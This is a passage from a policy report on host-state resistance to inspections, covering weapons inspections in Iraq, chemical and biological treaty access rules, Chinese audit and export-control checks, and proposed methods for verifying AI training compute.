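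Ekéus also set out special procedures for a small number of "sensitive sites", a form of managed access in which a few inspectors would go in first. He later told Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war that the procedures allowed some delay, but that inspectors would control the exits and watch from helicopters in the meantime (quoted in *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*). The United States and Britain did not welcome the procedures.

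On 16 July, less than four weeks after the joint statement, Iraqi officials stopped a team on a road that they said ran through "presidential areas". They stopped it again two days later. Nikita Smidovich, the team's Russian leader, said that Iraq had let him into one sensitive site but had not let him approach the other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bars U.N. Arms Experts From Entering ‘Sensitive Site’*. Ekéus's procedures did not help, because the inspectors could not get close enough to watch the site's exits.

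Aziz blamed confusion on both sides and offered to take inspectors to the site himself. They went on 21 July and found a transport and communications post belonging to the Special Republican Guard. Iraq said that vehicles seen nearby had been carrying concrete pillars that looked like Scud missiles. The visit came five days after the first refusal, too late to show whether this was true. In August Iraq reaffirmed its promise of access, but *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (Ekéus, 1996) reports that Aziz also asked UNSCOM to pause its investigation of concealment. Ekéus refused the request.

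### The expulsion of American inspectors

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekéus in July 1997. On 23 October the Council passed a resolution that threatened to restrict the travel of Iraqi officials if Iraq kept denying access, but China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya abstained. Six days later Aziz wrote that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM and that they had to leave. The United Nations' *UNSCOM* records that he also objected to the American U-2 aircraft that photographed Iraq for the commission. The timing suggests that Iraq hoped to exploit the split in the Council.

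Butler suspended operations the same day, saying that no country had the right to dictate the nationality of his staff. He later told reporters that Iraq's list of "Americans" included people from Britain, Canada and Denmark, according to the United Nations. On 12 November the Council unanimously imposed the travel restrictions, which President Clinton described as the first new sanctions on Iraq since the Gulf War. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out* reported that Butler withdrew the others too, saying that he would not accept an "illegal separation of nationalities". Six of the 78 people who left were American, according to IPS's *IRAQ* (1997). Nine staff stayed to look after the Baghdad centre.

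Losing six people would barely have reduced UNSCOM's manpower, and Aziz said that UNSCOM could carry on with anyone except Americans. Withdrawing everyone did more damage at first, because, as Butler told the United Nations press corps, every day without inspections harmed the monitoring. But the 1991 letters had given UNSCOM control over its own staff, and if Iraq could exclude Americans, it could exclude the British next. About a week later, Russia persuaded Iraq to let the inspectors return, including the Americans.

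Iraq's suspicion of the Americans turned out to have some basis. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors, so it could not easily show that they worked only for the UN. The spying shows that Iraq had a reason to fear inspectors even if it had no weapons to hide, but it does not justify excluding a whole nationality, since a Danish inspector could pass on information just as easily.

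### Presidential sites and the end of inspections

Iraq next tried to keep inspectors out of its presidential sites. In February 1998, with the United States preparing air strikes, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz. The text, in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UN Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), names eight presidential sites that inspectors could enter only with senior diplomats chosen by Annan. The usual procedures applied everywhere else. The memorandum also relied on a UN survey of each site's boundaries, which made it harder for Iraq to extend the exception to a nearby road.

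Inspectors and diplomats visited all eight sites in March and April and found no banned weapons. The inspectors reported that Iraq had emptied the buildings beforehand, and that those outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. The visits showed that UNSCOM could enter a palace, but Iraq had weeks to prepare for them.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended cooperation with inspections, and on 31 October it ended the remaining monitoring. It agreed to resume cooperation on 14 November, when American aircraft were already on their way to bomb it. A month later Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, a judgement that Russia disputed. On 16 December he withdrew his staff, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. He did so for their safety, as the IAEA did in Iran in 2025, although people often say that Iraq expelled the inspectors. Iraq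 then refused to let UNSCOM back.

### UNMOVIC and the troops at the border

A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA. Its inspectors were UN employees, and Blix said he would throw out anyone who worked for "other agencies". Iraq still rejected the new body, and for more than two years Blix trained inspectors he could not send there.

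Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, days after President George W. Bush threatened action at the UN General Assembly. In November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply". Several of its clauses dealt with Iraq's refusals in the 1990s. UNMOVIC and the IAEA would choose their own teams, so Iraq could not reject inspectors because of their nationality. The resolution also ended the special procedures for presidential sites. Inspectors could order Iraq to stop all movement in and around a site, including on the roads leading to it, and they could interview officials in private.

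Inspections resumed on 27 November. By 18 March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections, more than six a day, at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. Blix told the Council in January that Iraq had let inspectors into every site they wanted to see, promptly in all but one case, although it was still obstructing U-2 flights and private interviews. When UNMOVIC found that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly more than 150 kilometres, Iraq began destroying its stock under supervision, eliminating about 70 missiles in less than three weeks.

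The United States and Britain had by then assembled well over 200,000 troops in the region, and Blix acknowledged that this pressure had helped. The pressure probably mattered more than the wording of resolution 1441, because the Council had demanded immediate and unrestricted access since 1991 and Iraq had repeatedly refused. The new wording did help once the inspectors were in Iraq, because it left fewer details to argue about at the gate of a site.

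### What Iraq was hiding

After the invasion of March 2003, the United States sent a large team called the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. In 2004 the group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. The group did find a few old chemical munitions, and it judged that Saddam had hoped to revive some of his programmes after sanctions ended.

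Iraq was therefore probably hiding very little when it blocked the barracks in 1996 and the palaces in 1997. But a government that has destroyed its weapons may still want to keep foreigners away from its president's bodyguards. Iraq also had old documents to protect and a justified fear of American spying. Saddam and other former officials told American interrogators that he had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. They were prisoners with reasons to shape their accounts, but the accounts fit his conduct.

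Iraq had also obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s, when it was concealing a biological weapons programme. It had admitted to the programme less than a year before June 1996, when Ekéus said he was convinced Iraq was hiding weapons, some of them on moving trucks. He had good grounds for suspicion, but he was probably wrong about the stockpiles. Iraq behaved in much the same way whether it had a great deal to hide or little, so outsiders could not tell from its refusals alone how much it was hiding.

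The United States also treated missing records as evidence of weapons. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Research Paper* cites Blix's warning against assuming that something exists because nobody can account for it. Iraq, for example, had no complete records to prove that it had secretly destroyed the missiles.

Inspectors could sometimes settle questions that satellites could not. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council images of what he said were decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. They were probably water trucks, which inspectors had already seen there up close. Inspections could test particular accusations, though they could not prove that Iraq had no weapons anywhere. By March they were weakening the case against Iraq.

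### Why the pressure weakened

The Security Council could compel Iraq to accept inspections in 1991 because Iraq had just lost a war, sanctions blocked its oil exports, and the Council's permanent members agreed on what they wanted. All three conditions had weakened by the late 1990s.

Iraq's defeat mattered less once the coalition's armies had gone home. The United States had to send forces back to the Gulf for each new crisis, at considerable expense, and other governments grew tired of the threats. The Council also became more cautious. In June 1996 Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's delegate, noted with approval that its resolution avoided "the language of threat" (United Nations, 1996). The Council had called Iraq's conduct a "material and unacceptable breach" in June 1993, and it did not find Iraq in material breach again until resolution 1441.

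Sanctions caused great hardship among Iraqi civilians, and the Council eased them by letting Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. In February 1998 it raised the limit on sales to $5.256 billion every 180 days, or about $10.7 billion a year. This was right on humanitarian grounds, but it reduced the pressure on the government. The United States also weakened Iraq's incentive to admit inspectors. Resolution 687 promised to lift the export ban once Iraq had disarmed, but in March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she did not agree that disarmament would be enough. Even a favourable report from the inspectors might therefore not end the ban.

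The Council's main votes, as the Congressional Research Service lists them, show how far agreement among its members mattered.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | The Council's decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1060, June 1996 | 15–0–0 | Demanded access | Iraq refused access the next day |
| 1134, October 1997 | 10–0–5 | Threatened travel restrictions | Iraq ordered American inspectors out six days later |
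| 1137, November 1997 | 15–0–0 | Imposed travel restrictions | Iraq expelled the Americans the next day |
| 1154, March 1998 | 15–0–0 | Endorsed Annan's memorandum and warned of the "severest consequences" | Inspectors entered the presidential sites |
| 1194, September 1998 | 15–0–0 | Stopped its regular reviews of sanctions | Iraq ended monitoring in October |
| 1284, December 1999 | 11–0–4 | Created UNMOVIC | Iraq kept inspectors out until 2002 |
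| 1441, November 2002 | 15–0–0 | Gave Iraq a final opportunity | Inspections resumed within three weeks |

Divisions among Council members encouraged Iraq, but even a unanimous vote did not reliably get inspectors into a site. Iraq ignored three of the five unanimous demands in the table, at least at first. The two it obeyed came when American forces were ready to attack. In the March 1996 standoff, however, diplomatic pressure alone got inspectors into the ministry within a day. Iraq apparently had nothing to hide there, so it lost little by giving way.

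### The argument over coercion

Those who think coercion worked can cite UNSCOM, which destroyed a large chemical arsenal and exposed a biological programme that Iraq had denied having. Iraqi officials lied to UNSCOM for years, but it succeeded partly because it could check their statements against evidence from abroad. The Arms Control Association adds that Iraq apparently held back from some illegal programmes because it feared inspectors would catch it. It also notes that the Iraq Survey Group, with more time, staff and access, reached essentially the same result as UNMOVIC and the IAEA.

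Critics can reply that coercion secured access only while someone was ready to use force. The compromises of 1996 and 1998 each ended a crisis by giving some sites special treatment, but Iraq soon obstructed the inspectors again. The air strikes of December 1998 punished Iraq for obstruction but left the UN without inspectors there for almost four years. The inspections also failed to give the United States and Britain enough confidence to avoid war in 2003, even though Iraq had already disarmed.

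On this evidence, coercion worked better for finding and destroying weapons than for persuading other governments that none were left. Inspectors could count the shells they burned at Muthanna, but confidence that Iraq had no more weapons depended on records it had destroyed or never kept, and on the word of officials who had lied before.

Blix told the Council on 7 March 2003 that the main remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States did not want to keep its army waiting that long. On 17 March it advised the inspectors to leave. They flew out the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

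## Domestic law, commercial secrecy and access to private firms

In Iraq, the government owned the sites, guarded them and decided who could enter. In other countries, a refusal can also come from a legislature, a secrecy law or a company's legal department. Iran's parliament, for example, twice limited what the country's negotiators could agree to. Private companies own most AI data centres, so the closest precedents are inspections of chemical plants, drug factories and accounting firms.

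### The United States as a reluctant host

The United States pressed hard for inspections in Iraq and Syria, but many of its legislators were wary of inspections at home. The Senate approved the CWC in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions attached. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* then put the treaty into American law and set several limits on what OPCW inspectors may do.

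The widest limit in the 1998 act lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The CWC has no such exception. Under its strictest procedure, the challenge inspection, a member that suspects another of a violation can request an inspection at short notice. The host may protect its secrets during the visit but must still provide access. A President who refused outright would therefore probably break the treaty, and the 1998 act would be no defence.

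The act also forbids anyone to send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The CWC lets inspectors send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories, at least two of which must analyse them. Some approved laboratories are American, so the OPCW could still get a result, but governments that suspected the United States of hiding nerve agent would have to trust laboratories on American soil. The ban protects companies, since a rival's chemist might learn to copy a new catalyst from a few grams of it. It also makes it harder for the United States to object when another host keeps evidence at home, as Syria did with the gas cylinders from Douma.

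American businesses can turn away most government inspectors who lack a warrant, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1978 workplace safety case. The act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore tells the government to ask the owner's permission first, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can apply for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if an affidavit shows, among other things, that the convention covers the plant and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chose the plant by the agreed procedure. The company normally has no part in the hearing. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

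If the owner resists a challenge inspection, the US government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. If Russia accused an American company of making nerve agent, the government would have to persuade an American judge that there was good reason to believe the accusation, even though it might well be denying it in public. If Russia's evidence came from a spy whom it would not identify, the judge could easily refuse the warrant. The CWC leaves some room for this by letting a host take account of its constitution when granting access, but the inspectors would still be unable to enter the site.

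Other provisions make inspections easier for companies to accept. Staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not accompany the inspectors, so a company does not risk a pollution fine by admitting the OPCW to its plant. Inspectors may not look at prices, personnel files or research data unless the treaty requires it. A company that loses a trade secret can seek compensation from the US government. The act also requires an FBI agent to accompany every team.

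These limits have done less practical harm than their wording suggests. OPCW teams have regularly visited American chemical plants since 2000. The President's power to refuse matters mainly for challenge inspections. No member had requested one by mid-2002 (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), and none is known to have taken place since. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty but had never requested an inspection there. Tucker lists fear of a retaliatory request among the factors in such decisions.

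American chemical companies supported the CWC despite its intrusive inspections, partly because they stood to lose sales if the United States did not join. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the industry's association put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year. The companies had also helped write the rules for protecting their secrets.

### How managed access works

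Those rules are the CWC's provisions on managed access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure.

1. The two sides settle the perimeter. The member that requests the inspection marks an area on a map. The host can propose a different boundary, and the inspectors negotiate while they are being taken to the site.
2. The inspectors watch the exits. They log vehicles that leave, which makes it harder for the host to remove evidence during the negotiations.
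3. The team proposes a plan. After a briefing from the host, the inspectors name the buildings, records and people they want to see, and the two sides negotiate access to each place.
4. The host protects its secrets. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit the analysis of samples to whether a banned chemical is present, or let a single inspector into a room.
5. The host answers the question in another way. If it withholds full access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is happening there.
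6. The team reports what it saw and how far the host cooperated.

The host must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, which gives the host up to four and a half days to prepare. The inspection can last at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to more.

One of the permitted methods is random selection, which lets a host keep most of a site closed. If a site has 20 similar storerooms, only one contains weapons, and the inspectors may choose any five, they have a 25% chance of opening the room with the weapons. If five of the rooms contain weapons, the chance of opening at least one of them rises to about 81%. Random selection is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cheating than at finding one hidden room.

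Britain tested managed access in trial inspections of its own government sites. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, told Tucker's 2002 workshop that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access if staff prepared carefully. He also said that inspectors grew suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful. But the trials were friendly exercises. Tucker also notes that trials in Britain and elsewhere used teams of about ten people, while a real inspection of a large site could need many more.

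Managed access works best when inspectors can answer their question without learning commercial secrets. For example, a test that shows only whether sarin is present does not reveal how a company makes its pesticides. In biology, it is harder to answer the question without exposing such secrets.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors to check compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare relevant laboratories and factories, open some of them to visits, and accept investigations when another member suspected a violation.

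American drug companies accepted declarations and investigations but opposed "clarification visits", which would resolve questions about a declaration. Seachrist reported for BioWorld that three industry associations wrote to the Clinton administration in the late 1990s to object. They feared that a visit would bring a company the same bad publicity as an accusation and let a knowledgeable inspector learn valuable secrets. Industry officials also doubted that visits announced well in advance would catch anyone, because a plant could flush its equipment with bleach before the inspectors came.

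Some of this opposition was negotiable. In August 2000 members of the drug industry's association and the Federation of American Scientists published joint proposals in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier et al., 2000). They agreed that managed access should apply to every visit and that a site's managers, not government officials, should decide what inspectors could see. A manager knows which details are valuable and what else might satisfy the inspectors, but has less reason than a diplomat to care whether other governments are convinced. The two sides still disagreed about visits not prompted by an accusation, which the scientists considered essential.

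By July 2001 the negotiators had a 218-page draft. Over 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported it as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the draft even with changes. A Geneva official told Whitehair and Brugger (*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*) that no other country at the talks opposed the draft. Most delegations then saw no point in continuing.

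The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001) argued that the protocol would expose secrets without catching cheats. Chemical weapons need ingredients that only a limited number of recognisable plants can make. By contrast, the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites capable of biological weapons work, and they kept changing. Inspectors would see only a small sample of such sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley also said that managed access could backfire, because a company that covered its equipment to protect a trade secret might seem to be hiding a weapon and could clear its name only by revealing more.

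His point about numbers was strong, because almost any sizeable biological laboratory could do some weapons work. Visits could reveal little about weapons and still reveal much about business, because an expert who sees a row of fermenters can estimate a company's output without learning what it intends to grow in them. The United States' refusal to consider changes was harder to justify, since the draft already contained managed access rules much like those it had accepted for chemicals.

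The government also had secrets to protect. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biological defence programme of any country that had described one at the talks, and so had the most to lose. That September the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the work as defensive research, but inspectors might have found such projects hard to distinguish from a weapons programme.

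It is hard to say how much industry influenced the decision. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that that administration would have embraced the protocol, although it had heard the same complaints from drug companies. If she was right, the change of president mattered more than the lobbying. But a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, and a hostile industry would have made those votes harder to find. The threat of losing trade had helped to win over chemical companies, but drug companies faced no such threat if the United States stayed out of the protocol.

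The Arms Control Association reported that the United States later proposed alternatives that left out both the routine visits and the body that would have carried them out. But industry's view was not fixed. More than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug and biotechnology companies later helped the Washington research institute CSIS design trial inspections for their own plants.

### American inspection of Chinese auditors

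China resisted inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for more than a decade. The board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, which record what the auditors checked and what they found. The inspection requirement also applies to foreign auditors, and more than 50 foreign jurisdictions comply with it, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Signs Statement of Protocol* (2022).

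The Chinese government objected that auditors' work papers could contain state secrets. An auditor of an oil company, for example, might hold details of its reserves and its contracts with the army. Chinese rules kept such papers in the country unless officials approved their release. In 2019 a revised securities law also barred foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and prohibited companies and individuals from giving them documents without permission.

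The Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks could not obey both the American and Chinese governments. In 2014 an American judge ordered them suspended for six months because they had refused to give documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 2015 they settled for $500,000 each. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had signed a memorandum with Chinese regulators in 2013 on sharing documents, but the two sides were still negotiating over inspections years later (Jones Day, *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials*, 2022).

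In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented much of its 2019 sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act required the SEC to ban US trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB found that mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing inspections, which put about 200 companies at risk of a trading ban.

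On 26 August 2022 China agreed to admit the PCAOB's inspectors. The board's *Fact Sheet* lists three tests of complete access: the board had to be able to choose firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials, see whole work papers and keep what it needed, and interview anyone involved in an audit. Inspectors could read some sensitive details, such as personal data, but not take them away, which is a small form of managed access.

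National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* notes that the two governments described the deal differently and that it was unclear how far Chinese regulators would take part in the inspections. The PCAOB therefore tested the deal before accepting that China had complied. It sent 32 staff to Hong Kong that autumn to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, according to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*. Working in Hong Kong gave the Americans access to the documents and people they wanted, and China did not have to host inspectors on the mainland.

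In December 2022 the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had secured complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier findings. The board was judging its own success, and a negative finding would have moved companies closer to delisting, which would also have hurt American investors. But its inspection reports, published in May 2023, suggest that the access was real, since inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. That November the board fined PricewaterhouseCoopers' mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because staff had shared answers to training tests.

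The PCAOB made no new finding of obstruction in 2023 or 2024. China's consent is still conditional, and so is its companies' access to American investors. In December 2022, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so the companies would have less time to find another exchange if China closed its auditors' files again.

### Checks on exported technology

The United States also sends officials to see what foreign buyers do with sensitive American goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out these end-use checks before it licenses a sale or after the goods arrive. An official may visit a factory, ask to see a machine and compare it with the export documents. In China, the commerce ministry has to arrange the visit.

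The ministry could therefore obstruct a check just by not scheduling it. A former senior Commerce official told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that when officials did get in, they sometimes had only half a day. A short visit may be enough to find one machine but not to trace a large shipment of parts.

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a memorandum under which such obstruction could lead to restrictions on the Chinese buyer. BIS would put a company on its Unverified List if the host government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days after the request, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022). After another 60 days, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List.

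A company on the Unverified List can still buy many American goods, but sellers lose exemptions from licensing and must collect a written statement about how the buyer will use the goods. The much harsher Entity List can require a licence for every item subject to American export rules, and BIS often refuses to grant one. A company could lose most of its American supplies about four months after BIS asked for a visit, even if the company itself never refused the visit.

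The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) acknowledges that a company may qualify as a risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". This is harsh on an honest company whose government does not respond to BIS's requests. BIS argued that it could not prevent goods from reaching prohibited users without checking where they had gone. The rule also gives companies a reason to press their own government to allow inspections they would otherwise prefer to avoid.

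BIS added 31 Chinese companies, institutes and universities to the Unverified List that day, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). It also removed nine parties whose legitimacy it had verified. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second 60 days began at once for parties already on the list, so they had until early December.

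China became more cooperative within weeks. In December BIS removed another 27 parties after checking them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. In August 2023, shortly before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing, BIS removed 33 more, 27 of them Chinese. The removals show that China allowed checks it had previously held up, but not how much the officials saw. The commerce ministry still knew in advance where the officials were going.

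### End-use checks and AI chips

The rule applies to AI chips as it does to other controlled goods. For a large order, an official could visit the buyer's data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the seller's records. If the Chinese government prevented the visit, BIS could put the buyer on the Unverified List and then the Entity List. But the threat of being listed is weaker for AI chips than for most goods.

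Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips. A company that cannot buy them legally has less to lose from being put on the Entity List, although it might still lose other American supplies. A smuggler can also buy through a shell company in a third country and abandon it when BIS asks questions. A visiting BIS official would then find an empty office, no matter how much the local government helped.

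In January 2026 the United States began to consider some sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Licensed sales make end-use checks more useful, because the buyer could lose a legal supply. But an official who counted 5,000 chips at a site in March and again in September would not learn from those visits what the chips had computed in between.

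The Chinese government also has its own reasons for wanting companies to buy fewer American chips. In 2025 its regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering some Nvidia chips, as part of a push for domestic ones. A threat to cut off American chips puts little pressure on a government that is already discouraging its companies from buying those chips. This is a problem for proposals such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which would make access to advanced chips a reward for accepting oversight.

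China can retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. The following month China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used to make electronics and weapons. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The United States can still list a company for a missed inspection, but it now has to consider what China might withhold in return.

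### Why China gave more ground on audits

Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that PCAOB officials credited the delisting law for China's change of position. The timing supports this, since China had resisted inspections for years and signed an agreement 20 months after the law passed. But China also had unusual reason to reassure investors in 2022, because its economy was slowing and shares in its technology companies had fallen sharply. The threat of delisting might have achieved less if the country's economy and markets had been stronger.

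The delisting law also offered China a clearer bargain than the export rule did. If inspectors got complete access, the PCAOB would withdraw its finding and the companies could keep their listings. But a company that passed an end-use check could still be added to the Entity List for another reason. BIS added YMTC in December 2022, citing the risk that it would supply Chinese companies already on the list. On the day BIS announced its policy on obstructed checks, it imposed broad new controls on chip sales to China. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that cooperation would not restore much of the trade. Iraq had faced a similar problem in 1997, when the United States suggested that disarmament alone would not end sanctions.

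China also had less to hide in the audits than in end-use checks, which could take American officials into chip factories and research institutes that China considered strategic. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their auditors probably held some of the most sensitive papers. Most of the remaining companies were private businesses whose accounts had more commercial than military importance.

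The five departures also show how a host can escape this kind of pressure. Once a company gives up its American listing, the PCAOB has no right to inspect its audits. Similarly, a government laboratory that trained AI models on Chinese-made chips would have no American listing or supplier to lose.

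## What checks on AI training compute require from a host state

End-use checks can show where exported chips are, but not what they have calculated. To verify an agreement to limit training compute, inspectors would need to know how many AI chips a country has, where it keeps them and how it uses them. A reluctant host could interfere with each check in a different way.

No inspectorate has checked AI training compute yet, so the evidence consists of proposals. Researchers have published several detailed ones since 2024. They agree on a good deal, partly because some people worked on more than one of them.

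*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates declared computing from undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check that a data centre ran the jobs its operator reported. For undeclared computing, they have to rule out both unreported jobs at known data centres and hidden data centres. A host could report its declared sites accurately and still be training a banned model elsewhere.

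The methods also differ in how much help they need from the host. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into three groups. National technical means need little or no access to the suspected country. Access-dependent methods, such as inspections, need its approval. Hardware-dependent methods need rules on how manufacturers build chips, so that the chips can provide information about themselves. Most hardware-dependent methods also need somebody to enter the data centre at some point, so the inspectorate still depends on the host.

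### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Satellites can photograph the transmission lines and substations that supply a site, and infrared sensors can detect its heat. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, so they have an interest in showing that checks could work.

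Electricity use also roughly limits how much computing a site can do. A site that never draws more than 7 megawatts cannot run more than about 10,000 H100s at full power. But a site that trains a new model may use as much electricity as one that answers questions for millions of users. A host can also hide a data centre inside a plant that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a data centre. The inspectors would need the host's permission for these visits.

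Chip sales records can reveal computing capacity that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on chips instead of searching for secret buildings. A developer might split a training run between many small sites, but it would still need the chips, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. An inspectorate could therefore learn a lot about China's chips from records held in other countries. Checking the United States this way would be harder because many of the companies that design and sell the chips are American.

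Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Foreign records don't cover chips that Chinese companies make in China, either.

Some checks on AI training compute don't require the host state's consent. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One of the most feasible was a public database of news reports, company announcements, patents and shipping data, because researchers could build it without any state's consent. Krawec gave full hardware inventories from data centres a low rating because no international body has the power to demand them.

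Insiders can give other governments information that satellites cannot. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a host cannot end them by refusing visas, because engineers can report from abroad or online. The host can still frighten its engineers into silence. Baker and colleagues also point out that these programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

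*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that methods used from outside a country are of limited use for checking computations. Other governments can see a country's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but they cannot reliably learn in detail what the chips are doing.

### Counting chips inside the country

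Inspections of declared sites could begin with today's technology. The host would declare its data centres and list the chips in each by serial number, and inspectors would visit to check the list against the racks. They could test a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a host has secretly moved 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips elsewhere and put dummies in their place. Inspectors who test 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.99^300).

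Between visits, cameras at the doors and seals on the racks could show whether anyone had removed chips. Scher and Thiergart contrast this with a more advanced method, in which servers around the world estimate each chip's location by sending it a message and timing its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key to show that the reply came from that chip. An owner that managed to extract the key could install it in another device, leave that device in the declared building and move the chip.

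On-chip reporting would suit a host state that is reluctant to admit foreign inspectors, since it could reveal only a chip's general location. But it probably needs chips with much better security than today's. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for immature technology of this kind. For example, inspectors can count chips in person if on-chip reporting cannot yet reliably establish their location.

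This argument makes an agreement look more technically feasible but also more dependent on visas, because the methods governments could use soonest need the most visits. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, so a host would presumably admit the visitors. If that support later faded, the inspectorate might have no working technology to replace the visits.

An inspectorate that suspects a warehouse is an undeclared data centre, because of its power use or a whistleblower's report, has to look inside, preferably at short notice. Rows of server racks and heavy cooling equipment make a data centre easy to recognise. A host that delayed the visit could take the chips away by lorry, but removing the power connections and cooling pipes in the same time would be harder. Inspectors who found an empty hall with these fittings would have good reason to be suspicious but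 would not know how many chips it had held.

### Finding out what the chips compute

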